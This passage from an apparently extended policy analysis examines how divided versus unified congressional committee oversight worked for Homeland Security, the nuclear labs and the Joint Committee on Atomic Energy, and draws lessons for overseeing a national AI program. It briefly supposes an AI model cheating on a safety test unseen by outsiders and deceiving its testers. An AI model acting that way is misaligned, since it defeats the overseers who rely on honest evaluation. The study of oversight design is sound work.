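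Executives who reported more committees also reported that the White House had more influence relative to Congress. Across agencies, each step up the scale, such as from 1–2 committees to 3–4, was associated with a shift of 0.22 points toward the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. At that rate, going from no committees to nine or more would be roughly like going from both branches having "a good bit" of influence to the White House having "a good bit" and Congress only "some." Among executives in the same agency, each step was associated with a shift of only 0.07 to 0.09 points.

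The estimate of 0.22 from the comparison between agencies has a standard error of 0.11, so the true figure could plausibly be near zero or about twice as large.

It is also hard to tell whether having more committees caused the difference. Clinton and colleagues adjusted for the number of policy areas an agency handled, its political leanings and whether its work was a priority for Bush. They also checked whether growing White House involvement had attracted more committees, and found little sign of it. Committee jurisdictions change slowly, which makes it more likely that the committees came first. But the study covers a single Congress, and the same executives reported both the number of committees and how much influence Congress had. An executive frustrated with Congress might list many committees and also play down their influence, which would create a correlation even if Congress had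 not lost any control.

The researchers could not establish why Congress had less influence. The committees might have disagreed with one another, or coordinating them might have taken too much effort. In 30 agencies with enough data, differences in the committees' political views had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for the number of committees. This result fits Gailmard's model, but the researchers describe this part of their evidence as weak.

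Executives in prominent parts of the Pentagon, such as the Missile Defense Agency, reported oversight by an average of seven to eight committees, compared with three to four for less visible parts, such as the Defense Logistics Agency. A prominent AI program could therefore attract many committees even at the Pentagon, which has a clear main overseer in each chamber. Independent commissions, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, scored 0.78 points closer to Congress than other agencies, a difference equal to more than three steps on the committee scale. An AI agency's legal form may therefore matter more than the number of committees overseeing it. However, an agency like NASA, with a single head whom the president can fire, would not have a commission's independence.

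From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will again face a Republican president, as in the survey. But even a great deal of congressional influence over an AI program would not necessarily make it safer, because Congress could use that influence to demand faster results.

### The Department of Homeland Security

The best-known case of divided oversight is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002 by merging 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Border Patrol. Congress did not merge the committees that oversaw them. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended that each chamber choose one permanent committee as the "principal point of oversight" and have no more than one Appropriations subcommittee for the department.

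Congress had already created a single Appropriations subcommittee for homeland security in each chamber. The authorizing committees were much harder to change. In the Senate, the party whips, Harry Reid and Mitch McConnell, proposed giving the Governmental Affairs Committee jurisdiction over most of the department. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2009), a nonprofit news organization, the leaders of other committees then spent two days using amendments to take their subjects back. When the resolution passed 79 to 6 in October 2004, the renamed Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee had lost customs, immigration, flood insurance, the Secret Service, the Coast Guard and airport screening.

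The House's temporary homeland security committee included nine chairs of rival committees. In January 2005 Republicans agreed to make it permanent, but only after a late-night session in which the chairs of Transportation, Judiciary, and Energy and Commerce secured the subjects they most wanted to keep. Nearly a decade later, Michael McCaul, then the committee's chair, complained in *Statement from Congressman Michael T. McCaul* (2014) that it had primary jurisdiction over only two of the Department of Homeland Security's seven operating agencies.

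Fights over jurisdiction slowed legislation. In 2006 three Senate committees wrote nearly identical port security bills, and a lawyer for one of them recalled arguing about jurisdiction from 7 a.m. to 1 a.m. for 30 straight days. Between 2002 and 2014 Congress never passed a comprehensive authorization bill for the department. McCaul argued that this gave power to the executive branch, which matches the pattern Clinton and colleagues found.

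Party leaders can sometimes overcome these divisions. Eight House committees had a claim to a 2007 bill carrying out more of the commission's recommendations, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi bypassed the usual process and put the Homeland Security Committee in the lead. Even then, its staff had to negotiate with the other seven committees, in meetings of up to about a hundred people.

There is also some evidence that the department used the divisions to its advantage. In November 2012 John Pistole, the head of the airport screening agency, declined to testify before the House Aviation subcommittee because the subcommittee had no jurisdiction over his agency. The department's inspector general accepted an invitation to the same hearing. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, said that when committees send conflicting messages, the department likely ignores them all and "does what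 it wants to do."

Chertoff was speaking to a 2013 task force of former officials and current and former lawmakers, whose report McCaul submitted to the House. The report's example closest to AI safety is about biological weapons. The government kept a list of 75 biological threats, although experts thought only about a dozen deserved close attention. According to former Senator Bob Graham, Congress could not agree on a shorter list because each committee wanted an agency it oversaw to be responsible for the list. Committees could have the same argument over whether the Commerce or Energy Department should decide which AI models are dangerous.

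In 2012 House committees also backed competing cybersecurity bills that gave authority to different agencies, and none passed both chambers. In December 2015 Congress did pass a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, so the division among committees delayed action but did not prevent it.

### How much time did all this oversight take?

Later counts of the department's overseers vary, partly because they include different groups. PolitiFact reported the department's own figure of 108 committees and subcommittees in 2011. The task force counted 92 in the Congress of 2011 and 2012, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups. The Pentagon, with a far larger budget, answered to 36 committees and subcommittees.

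The work was more concentrated than it appears from these numbers. In 2011 and 2012 the Homeland Security and Appropriations committees accounted for about 69% of the department's hearings, briefings and other dealings with House committees. The pattern in the Senate was similar. Many of the other committees had only occasional contact with the department.

The total workload was still heavy. The 2007–2008 figures come from the Center for Public Integrity, the 2009 and 2011–2012 figures from documents McCaul submitted, and the 2013 figures from Ritger's *Why Congress Is the Biggest Obstacle to Stopping the Next Terrorist Attack* (2014).

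| Period | Hearings | Briefings |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | More than 370 | More than 5,000 |
| 2009 | 166 | More than 2,000 |
| 2011–2012 | 289 | More than 4,300, including other contacts |
| 2013 | 105 | More than 1,650 |

For comparison, officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which was about the same size, attended 183 hearings and gave 413 briefings in 2007 and 2008. They testified before just two committees.

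The task force estimated that Homeland Security spent 66 work-years answering questions from Congress in 2009, at a cost of $10 million. The department had more than 200,000 employees, so this was about 0.03% of their time. Most of that time probably did not go to hearings. The department estimated that the average testimony took 60 hours to prepare, so testimony for its 232 witnesses in 2009 would have taken about seven work-years. The rest presumably went to briefings, written questions and more than 11,000 letters.

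The burden on senior officials was more serious. From January 2003 to August 2004, Congress heard testimony 25 times from Asa Hutchinson, the official in charge of border and transportation security. Six of those appearances fell in a single month. A national AI program would have a similar problem if only a few people could explain its safety tests, because each briefing would take them away from testing.

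Hearings fell from 166 in 2009 to 105 in 2013, although Congress had not consolidated its committees. The workload evidently depends on how active the committees are as well as how many there are.

Most of the criticism comes from people who ran the department or served on the 9/11 Commission, and the task force openly used its members' experience as evidence. They know the subject well, but officials have an interest in answering fewer questions. But one official, Bob Stephan, who was responsible for protecting infrastructure, thought the amount of oversight in that area was mostly about right. The department also had the difficult job of combining 22 agencies, so it would probably have struggled even if only one committee in each chamber had overseen it.

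### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The nuclear weapons laboratories are another often-cited case, but the problem there seems to have been neglect more than division. Congress asked a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, to examine how the government managed its nuclear weapons work, including the laboratories. In their *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (2014), Augustine and Mies told senators in April 2014 that the country's nuclear deterrent was still viable. But Mies called the governance of the National Nuclear Security Administration "fundamentally flawed" and said that its design had produced "numerous redundancies, confused authorities and weakened accountability," according to Exchange Monitor's trade publication *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 13*.

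Mies was describing executive branch offices, so his description is not evidence about committees. The panel's leaders also criticized Congress, but mainly for paying too little attention. Mies (2016) told a House committee that nuclear weapons had become "orphans in both the Executive and Legislative branches" since the end of the Cold War. He said this neglect had contributed to distrust in Congress and a loss of expertise across the nuclear complex.

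The nuclear weapons agency has fairly few main overseers, the Armed Services committees and the Energy and Water subcommittees. Clear committee responsibility evidently did not guarantee that many members would take an interest. An AI program would attract plenty of attention at first, but members might neglect its safety unit in the same way once the subject became routine.

In 2016 Congress ordered another panel to track the agency's progress, and the resulting National Academies report noted that the agency had taken several steps to address the earlier criticism.

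### The case for overlapping committees

Defenders of the existing committees make a serious argument that the committees' expertise is hard to replace and their overlap is useful. During the homeland security debate, Representative John Mica said there was "no substitute for expertise, institutional knowledge, and experience," and that only the standing committees had them. An adviser to Reid told the Center for Public Integrity that there could not be "too many eyes" on protecting the country. Lamar Smith, then chair of House Judiciary, said in 2011 that Congress had meant to create a "purposeful redundancy."

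Engineers fit backup parts for the same reason, in case the first part fails. If one committee has a 60% chance of noticing a problem, two committees that work just as hard and independently have an 84% chance that at least one will notice it. Adding a second committee makes detection worse only if free riding is severe enough to cut each committee's own chance from 60% to below about 37%.

Law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell compared unified and redundant structures for intelligence agencies and their overseers in a 2006 *California Law Review* article. Clinton and colleagues list O'Connell among the scholars who think redundant committees can help expose misconduct, provided the committees are independent and don't work at cross-purposes. Gailmard cites the same article to show that overlapping jurisdiction is still an issue in intelligence oversight. Committees overseeing a secret AI program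 would often lack that independence, since the program's managers would control what every committee saw.

Overlap also makes it harder for an agency to win over all its overseers. A program's main committee may come to protect it, partly because members usually see the program's managers more often than its opponents. Critics accused the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of this. A second committee may have different interests.

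Two Senate committees took opposite sides over the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. That October the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had known about it for years, approved a bill to continue it with new limits. In the same week Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to end it. Judiciary had jurisdiction over surveillance law, and in June 2015 Congress passed a successor to Leahy's bill. If Intelligence had held sole jurisdiction, the program's critics would probably have had a much harder time. But the public debate started only after an illegal leak, even though some Judiciary members had already received classified briefings.

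Several committees can also look into the same incident. In July 2012 three peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge and reached the building where the government stored highly enriched uranium. The House Armed Services and House Energy and Commerce committees both held hearings. By then the Energy Department's inspector general had already reported broken cameras and a poor response by the guards, so the hearings probably did more to put pressure on the department than to uncover new failures.

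A committee that cannot write a program's laws may still be able to change what the program does by holding oversight hearings. *Congress in the Administrative State*, a law review article, argues that these hearings significantly affect how agencies behave and that scholars have underestimated them.

### Fire alarms

When several committees oversee an agency, its critics have more chances to find a chair sympathetic to their complaints. This fits a theory proposed by McCubbins and Schwartz (1984). *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* distinguishes "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress inspects an agency's work on its own initiative, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it relies on citizens and interest groups to report problems. Congress can support fire alarm oversight by giving people access to information and ways to challenge the agency's decisions. McCubbins and Schwartz argue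 that members prefer fire alarms because they take less time and let members take credit for helping people who complain. A lack of routine inspections therefore does not prove that Congress is neglecting an agency.

Fire-alarm oversight also depends on legislators responding to complaints. A complainant might contact five committees and get no help from any of them. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that researchers know much more about the rules Congress uses to control agencies than about when individual legislators decide to step in.

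Fire-alarm oversight works best when outsiders can see the problem. A city that loses a homeland security grant knows about it and can call its representative, but almost nobody outside a secret laboratory would know that an AI model had cheated on a safety test. Gailmard suggests that costly audits may be necessary when interest groups lack the relevant information. Congress would need to inspect a classified AI program more routinely than it does most agencies, because reports of problems would come mostly from employees willing to risk their careers.

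### Overlap and gaps

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing overlap, where more than one committee watches the same activity, with gaps, where no committee does. A program can have both. For example, several committees may watch its construction budget while none checks its safety tests. The table applies this distinction to possible arrangements for a national AI program.

| Arrangement | Overlap or gap | Likely problem |
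|---|---|---|
| House Science and Energy and Commerce both oversee a safety unit in the Energy Department | Overlap | Each leaves the detailed work to the other, or they make conflicting requests |
| Three Appropriations subcommittees separately fund the data center, the training team and the safety unit | Gap for the program as a whole | Nobody compares spending on safety with spending on development |
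| Officials tell only the four party leaders about a secret White House program | Gap | No committee knows that there is anything to investigate |

Merging committees could reduce the first problem, but it would not reduce the third unless the new committee also had a legal right to the information. A merger could also create a gap in oversight if the new committee ignored a subject that one of the old committees had followed closely.

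Most of the evidence concerns overlap or the number of committees. In Gailmard's model, both committees can investigate the agency, and each sees what the other learns. If secrecy kept House Intelligence's findings from House Science, House Science would be less tempted to rely on them, but it might also be unable to investigate for itself. Clinton and colleagues counted committees but could not tell whether five of them were watching the same office or five different ones. The homeland security case includes both situations. Representative Loretta Sanchez, who served on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that "everybody knows a little bit" but nobody looked at the whole picture.

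A committee can also leave a gap in oversight by not using its jurisdiction. MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, studied House Energy and Commerce's oversight hearings from 1969 to 2018 and found that oversight declined substantially from the late 1980s, and that the committee increasingly examined policies instead of agency officials' actions. If the Energy Department ran a national AI program, House Science might therefore have to check the program's safety tests without help from Energy and Commerce.

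Very little of this evidence measures safety. The survey measured influence, the homeland security figures are mostly counts of committees, meetings and hours, and the nuclear panel's leaders were mainly concerned with management. None of it compares how often Congress learned of serious safety failures under unified and divided oversight, or how quickly agencies then corrected them. Researchers could learn more from a case in which Congress changed the committees while the technology and its dangers stayed much the same. Congress came close to this in 1977, when it broke up its single committee on atomic energy.

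## Did one powerful committee make atomic energy safer?

From 1946 to 1977 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the whole American atomic program, from hydrogen bombs to power plants. That makes it the closest precedent for unified oversight of a secret national technology program. The committee had extraordinary influence over the agency it oversaw, which it used mostly to get more weapons and reactors built. It won some safety reforms in the 1950s, but by the 1970s most of the pressure for safety came from outside the committee.

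### A committee with almost complete control

The Joint Committee grew out of a dispute over which committee should handle atomic energy legislation. In October 1945, allies of the War Department introduced a bill that would have kept atomic energy largely under military control. The House sent it to the Military Affairs Committee, which approved it the next month. Several senators objected that sending the bill to their own Military Affairs Committee would suggest that atomic energy was only a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the Senate instead set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, which wrote a rival bill. President Truman signed McMahon's bill on August 1, 1946. The law put the program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with five members and created the Joint Committee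 to oversee it.

The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from the same party in each chamber's group. Party leaders usually chose senior members, including some from the Armed Services and foreign policy committees. Members could keep their other committee seats and serve as long as they liked, so few left. The committee had about 20 staff, while the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

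The 1946 act gave the committee jurisdiction over all bills and other matters relating primarily to the AEC or to atomic energy, civilian and military. It could report bills to both chambers, which no other permanent joint committee has been able to do in modern times. It usually sent the House and Senate identical bills. If the two chambers passed different versions, members of the Joint Committee represented both sides in the formal negotiations. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the annual bills authorizing the AEC's work needed such negotiations.

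The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress required the Pentagon to do the same for its atomic work and told every other agency to provide atomic information on request. The committee insisted on hearing about decisions while they were pending and it could still change them.

Other members of Congress knew much less. Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. Many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about nuclear weapons, according to a 1974 White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The file concerns a bill to require the Joint Committee to report to both chambers once a year.

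The committee could also block some executive actions. Under a 1951 law, the executive branch had to submit any proposal to share secret atomic data with another country to the committee, then wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later added similar rules for long-term electricity contracts, some payments to contractors and decisions about what information to keep secret. The threat of a veto was often enough to get the AEC to change its plans. Congress could not give a committee this power today because the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in *Chadha* in 1983.

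The committee's control over money grew more slowly. At first the AEC had permanent authorization, so it did not need a new authorizing law each year. Congress began to require authorization for new construction in 1954 and extended the requirement to all the AEC's activities in 1963. From 1951, up to three of the committee's senators also joined the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered the atomic budget. The House Appropriations Committee never agreed to a similar arrangement, and it often clashed with the Joint Committee.

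### Expertise and influence

The committee's greatest strength was that its members and staff knew the subject. Chet Holifield of California and Melvin Price of Illinois, both Democrats, joined at the start and were still members more than 25 years later. They had outlasted several AEC chairs and could remember what those chairs had promised.

The committee could also make the AEC act. Admirers credit it with helping bring about the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile Navy leaders. In 1958 the committee's senators confirmed John McCone as AEC chair only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. He later sided with them even against the president's budget policies.

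In a 1961 study of the committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal called it "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation." They concluded that if ordinary committees had overseen atomic energy, the country would almost certainly have spent less on it and had less advanced technology. This supports the theory that an agency with one overseer pays more attention to Congress, but it does not show that the overseer will ask for safety.

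The committee's legal powers don't fully explain its influence either. It was fairly passive for its first three years, even though it already had exclusive jurisdiction and the right to information. It became much more assertive in late 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and began urging a cautious AEC to expand its programs. Its power also depended on the executive branch, which was often unable or unwilling to resist it.

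### The reactor near Detroit

The committee's best-known safety success concerned the location of a reactor. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers reported in June that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public.

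Lewis Strauss, the AEC chair, did not publish the report. When the Joint Committee asked for it, the AEC offered a copy only if the committee would keep it confidential. The committee refused, and in August the AEC approved construction anyway. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chair, told Michigan's governor about the report, and labor unions challenged the permit.

In 1957 Congress passed a law that the Joint Committee had written. It made the safety panel permanent, required the panel to publish its reports on reactors, and required a public hearing before the AEC licensed a reactor. The unions lost in the Supreme Court in 1961, and the reactor opened two years later. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of its fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

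In this case a single committee noticed that the AEC was hiding a safety warning, understood the warning, and changed the law within about a year. A committee without its own experts and exclusive jurisdiction would have struggled to move so fast. But Anderson was already in a bitter feud with Strauss. He and other Democrats also wanted the government to build reactors itself, while Strauss preferred to have private companies build them. The safety panel's report gave them a new argument against Strauss, whom they already distrusted.

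### Radiation limits and unpublished accident studies

In 1957 the Joint Committee also held public hearings on fallout from nuclear tests. Scientists disagreed about the danger, and the published record ran to more than 2,200 pages. Holifield, who led the hearings, concluded that the AEC had been playing down the danger.

The committee was less open to criticism of nuclear power plants. In 1957, the AEC published a study at the committee's request, estimating that a very severe accident could kill up to 3,400 people. When the AEC updated the study in 1964 and 1965, its scientists found that the worst accident at a larger reactor could kill far more people. The committee accepted a letter from the AEC acknowledging that the damage could be greater, and the AEC did not publish the new work until 1973. No other committee had the jurisdiction or the expertise to demand more information.

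Holifield's attitude to radiation also seemed to change when the critics turned from weapons to power plants. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, argued that the agency's radiation limits were far too loose. They eventually estimated that if everyone in the country received the maximum average dose the rules allowed, about 32,000 more people would die of cancer each year. The AEC replied that actual doses were a small fraction of the limit.

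Gofman and Tamplin testified in November 1969 before a Senate pollution subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie, which did not control the AEC's laws. The Joint Committee heard them two months later. Its chair, Holifield, defended the existing limits, and Livermore later took away most of Tamplin's staff. But in 1971 the AEC proposed keeping doses near reactors to about 1% of the existing limit for individuals. The next year, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that Gofman and Tamplin's hypothetical case would cause about 6,000 deaths a year. This was much lower than their estimate, but the panel agreed that the limit was needlessly high.

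The critics were therefore partly right. Muskie's subcommittee could not rewrite the AEC's rules, but it gave Gofman and Tamplin an official audience when the committee that usually oversaw the AEC was unsympathetic.

The Joint Committee did listen to at least one critic of nuclear power, Elizabeth Hogan, who had testified at its hearings on reactor licensing. In October 1967 it forwarded a letter from her to Glenn Seaborg, the AEC chair, and asked for the AEC's comments (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1967). Although this was a fair way to get a response to her complaint, it was a poor check on whether the complaint was true, because the technical answer would come from the agency she was criticizing.

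### Emergency cooling

The dispute over emergency cooling was more serious, because it concerned a safety system in nearly every large American reactor. If a main pipe broke, the system was supposed to flood the core with water to keep the fuel from melting. Engineers at the AEC's Idaho test station tested a small model of the system in late 1970 and early 1971. Most of the emergency water escaped through the break without cooling the core.

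The model was crude, and a full-sized reactor might have behaved differently. The AEC issued temporary rules in June 1971 and opened a public hearing on them in January 1972. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cross-examined the AEC's experts at the hearing. Several engineers from the AEC's laboratories admitted that they doubted the rules were strict enough, and some had felt pressure to keep quiet. The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages. In December 1973 the AEC adopted stricter rules, which among other changes lowered the maximum fuel temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

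The Joint Committee had the legal right to discover these doubts earlier, but its members were more interested in the breeder, a new type of reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, oversaw both the breeder and safety research, and gave the breeder priority. In May 1973, the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the staff and took safety research away from Shaw. She did not ask for the Joint Committee's approval, though it normally expected to be asked. Some members and staff were annoyed, while others admired her firmness.

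The outsiders succeeded because they could question the engineers directly, under rules that required a public hearing. Unlike the AEC and the Joint Committee, they had a motive to find problems.

### Why the overseer became a promoter

The AEC had to both promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. The historian J. Samuel Walker writes that the AEC was mainly responsible for civilian nuclear safety until 1975. The Joint Committee had the same conflict, because its members wanted the technology to succeed and usually criticized the AEC for moving too slowly. A strict safety rule could delay the program that gave the committee its importance.

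The two organizations also exchanged staff. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a scathing history in a trade magazine, describes the career of James Ramey, an AEC lawyer who became the committee's executive director in 1956. President Kennedy nominated him as an AEC commissioner in 1962, and he stayed until 1973. His experience made him well informed and effective, but it also gave one of the AEC's leaders close ties to the staff who were supposed to check the agency's work.

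POWER adds that members made sure AEC money reached their own states and districts, and that the AEC turned to them when the White House wanted to cancel a failing project. The magazine is openly hostile to the committee, but some committee members had similar concerns. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican, complained in 1960 that it was often unclear which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. Symington was shocked by how closely the committee worked with the agencies it oversaw, and by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear program.

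In 1976 Common Cause, a group that campaigns for cleaner government, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." By then the committee had few defenders besides its own members and the industry.

### What Baumgartner and Jones found

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used nuclear power as their main example of how a powerful industry can suddenly lose political support. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) set out the plan for what became their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They followed eight issues through the 20th century, including pesticides, smoking and car safety. For each issue, they collected and sorted records of congressional hearings, news coverage and regulation to see how attention and opinion had changed.

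Political scientists have called the early arrangement in nuclear power a policy monopoly, in which a few institutions control a subject and share a favorable idea of it. Here the institutions were the Atomic Energy Commission, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the industry, and they shared the idea that atomic power would be cheap and clean. As long as the public agreed, few other politicians had a reason to get involved. People who disagreed could go "venue shopping," or look for a more sympathetic committee, court or state government.

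*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how nuclear regulation then became much stricter. From the late 1960s, environmental groups, local residents and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety. News coverage increased, and in the 1970s negative articles began to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees held hearings on nuclear power, and a growing share of them were critical. Courts applied a 1969 environmental law to reactors the AEC had already licensed, and states used their planning powers to delay new ones.

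Baumgartner and Jones think each change encouraged the others. A critical hearing led to news stories, which gave other committees a reason to hold hearings too. In *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993) found that committees tend to view an issue in their own way, and that other committees often claim the issue when people begin to see it differently. For example, one committee could see a reactor as an energy project while another saw it as a source of pollution.

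New committees could hold hearings on nuclear power before they had authority to write nuclear laws. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, studied hearings from 1945 to 1986 and found that rival committees used hearings not tied to a bill to claim new subjects and push reluctant committees to act. Muskie's 1969 hearing fits this pattern.

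These studies measure attention and tone, not safety. A critical hearing can expose a real danger, exaggerate a minor one or repeat what everyone knows. In the data, more committees and more criticism came before tighter regulation, but the studies don't measure how many accidents that regulation prevented.

### Did new committees cause the change?

Nuclear power's decline was already well under way when Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, so the abolition cannot have started it. Delmas and Heiman (2001) date the beginning of the decline to about 1971 in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*. American companies ordered 231 reactors through 1974, 15 more from 1975 through 1977, and none after that.

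The informal spread of jurisdiction came earlier, so it is a more plausible cause. By the beginning of 1977, more than a dozen committees had gained some oversight of nuclear energy. But this spread coincided with the change in public opinion, so their effects are hard to separate. Lichter, in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, links the growing number of hearings, and their sharper tone, to souring public opinion. Members of Congress may have started holding hearings mainly because voters were worried.

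Electricity demand also grew more slowly than expected in the 1970s, and the cost of building reactors rose sharply. Companies would have canceled some reactors even if Congress had changed nothing.

Delmas and Heiman compare the United States with France, where support for nuclear power also fell, from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978, and there were large, sometimes violent protests. France kept building reactors anyway, and eventually got more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power. French critics had little access to the courts, and parliament usually followed the government, while American critics could go to judges, state officials and several committees. The comparison suggests that a change in opinion has much more effect when critics have somewhere to take their complaints.

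France also differed in having few other sources of energy, a state-owned electricity company, and more standardized reactors. And the comparison combines the effects of courts, states and committees, so it can't isolate what the extra committees did.

Delmas and Heiman's model helps explain how a change of opinion in Congress and deeper division there might together let courts make nuclear policy stricter. Suppose policy is measured on an invented scale from 0, full support for the industry, to 10, a ban. Congress wants 3 and will tolerate anything from 2 to 4. Judges who want 9 can move policy only as far as 4, because Congress would overturn anything stricter. If Congress later wants 6 but is more divided, and therefore slower to intervene, it tolerates anything from 4 to 8, and the judges can move policy to 8.

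Policy has moved 4 points, three from the change in what Congress wants and one from its division. Division could matter more with different numbers, and the model gives no estimate of the real ones. The model also treats Congress as a single actor, so "division" here means disagreement among members, not the number of committees. The most likely explanation for the real change is that opinion, costs and the courts caused most of it, while the new committees made it faster and harder to reverse.

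### How Congress divided the committee's powers

Congress took the Joint Committee apart in stages. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. The law gave reactor regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved research and weapons to another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. The same month, the House gave its Interior Committee a special oversight role in civilian nuclear energy, including waste. Interior could now study the subject officially, though the Joint Committee still handled the bills.

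The House took away the Joint Committee's lawmaking role in January 1977, and the Senate reassigned nuclear subjects among its own committees the next month. As in the cases King studied, the rule changes mostly confirmed what committees were already doing. In August, the two chambers agreed on a bill to abolish the committee, and President Carter signed it on September 20.

| Subject | House committee from 1977 | Senate committee from 1977 |
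|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Civilian research and development | Science and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Regulation of power plants | Interior and Insular Affairs, with a role for Interstate and Foreign Commerce | Environment and Public Works |
| Nuclear exports | International Relations | Foreign Relations, with a role for Governmental Affairs |

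The new arrangement had more committees, but it separated the people who paid for reactor research from those who oversaw reactor safety. In each chamber, the main committee for the NRC no longer had to defend the government's own reactor projects. Congress could have achieved much of this separation with two committees instead of half a dozen.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) also preserved the Joint Committee's strongest right to information by requiring the Energy Secretary and the NRC to keep every committee with jurisdiction over their work "fully and currently informed." The Defense and State Departments had a similar duty on national security matters. If two committees had a claim to one of the Joint Committee's old files, each could get a copy. Borrowing agency staff became less convenient, since the new committees had to pay for them and get another committee's permission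 first.

Congress therefore divided the jurisdiction but kept the information available to the new committees. Under today's notice laws for special access programs, a second committee would often lack the rights they had.

### Three Mile Island

An early test of the new system began four days after Carter signed the law. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they discovered the mistake in time.

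An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged the company to warn other operators, but it did not. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to get the agency to take the problem seriously, and met with two of its commissioners in March 1979. Days later, on March 28, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made nearly the same mistake with a similar reactor. About half of the reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped.

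Several committees could have asked about Davis-Besse, but apparently none did in time. The Joint Committee might have missed it too, since the warning had not reached the NRC's leaders. A committee can use its right to information only if the agency has recognized that the information matters, or if someone inside the agency tells the committee directly.

After the accident, the new committees, the House Interior Committee and a Senate subcommittee on nuclear regulation, investigated, and in 1980 Congress used the NRC's authorization bill to require better emergency planning around reactors. The industry also set up its own inspection body. American reactors became more reliable over the following decades, but the accident changed so much at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new committees.

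### How far the comparison with AI goes

In the 1940s and 1950s the government could keep most knowledge about atomic energy within a small group. Under the 1946 act, information about atomic weapons and materials was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the AEC released it. Most members of Congress knew little about atomic energy, and Congressional Research Service analysts think this helped the Joint Committee get its way. Far more is public about AI, and many members already have strong opinions on it, so they would be less likely to leave the subject to 18 colleagues. In a classified national program, however, other members could find it as hard to see the test results as Symington found it to learn the number of atomic bombs.

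The government built the atomic industry, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954, whereas private companies already build the leading AI models. A committee that controlled one agency's laws would therefore have much less control over the technology as a whole than the Joint Committee had. It would also face a rich industry from its first day, which the Joint Committee did not, so it could become a promoter of AI sooner.

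AI also develops much faster than nuclear power did. A nuclear plant took between 4 and 16 years to build, which gave Congress time to learn about a design before many people lived near a plant that used it. The emergency cooling dispute lasted about three years, from the first failed tests to the final rules. In that time, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow roughly a thousandfold at METR's estimated rate. An overseer that learned as slowly as the Joint Committee did in the 1940s would still be studying models that the program no longer used.

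Radiation is easier to measure than most of the dangers of AI. Gofman and the AEC disagreed about how many deaths a dose would cause, but they could measure the dose in the same unit. There is no comparable unit for a model's tendency to deceive its testers. This difference between radiation and AI is smaller for rare reactor accidents. Nobody had deliberately broken a main pipe in a full-sized reactor, so engineers relied on calculations and small-scale models. They argued about whether the results applied to full-sized reactors, much as AI evaluators argue about simulated tests.

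The Joint Committee learned about plans while it could still change them, and it had staff who could understand them. These are the parts of its design that would transfer best to AI oversight. An AI overseer could have the same right to information before a training run without having sole jurisdiction over AI.

A legal right to information would not be enough by itself. The House and Senate intelligence committees have been entitled to be kept "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s, yet presidents have sometimes told them much less than the Joint Committee demanded. The AEC had stronger reasons to cooperate because it needed the committee to pass its annual authorization, confirm its leaders and defend it against budget cuts. An AI program with permanent authority and several sources of money would need its overseers much less.

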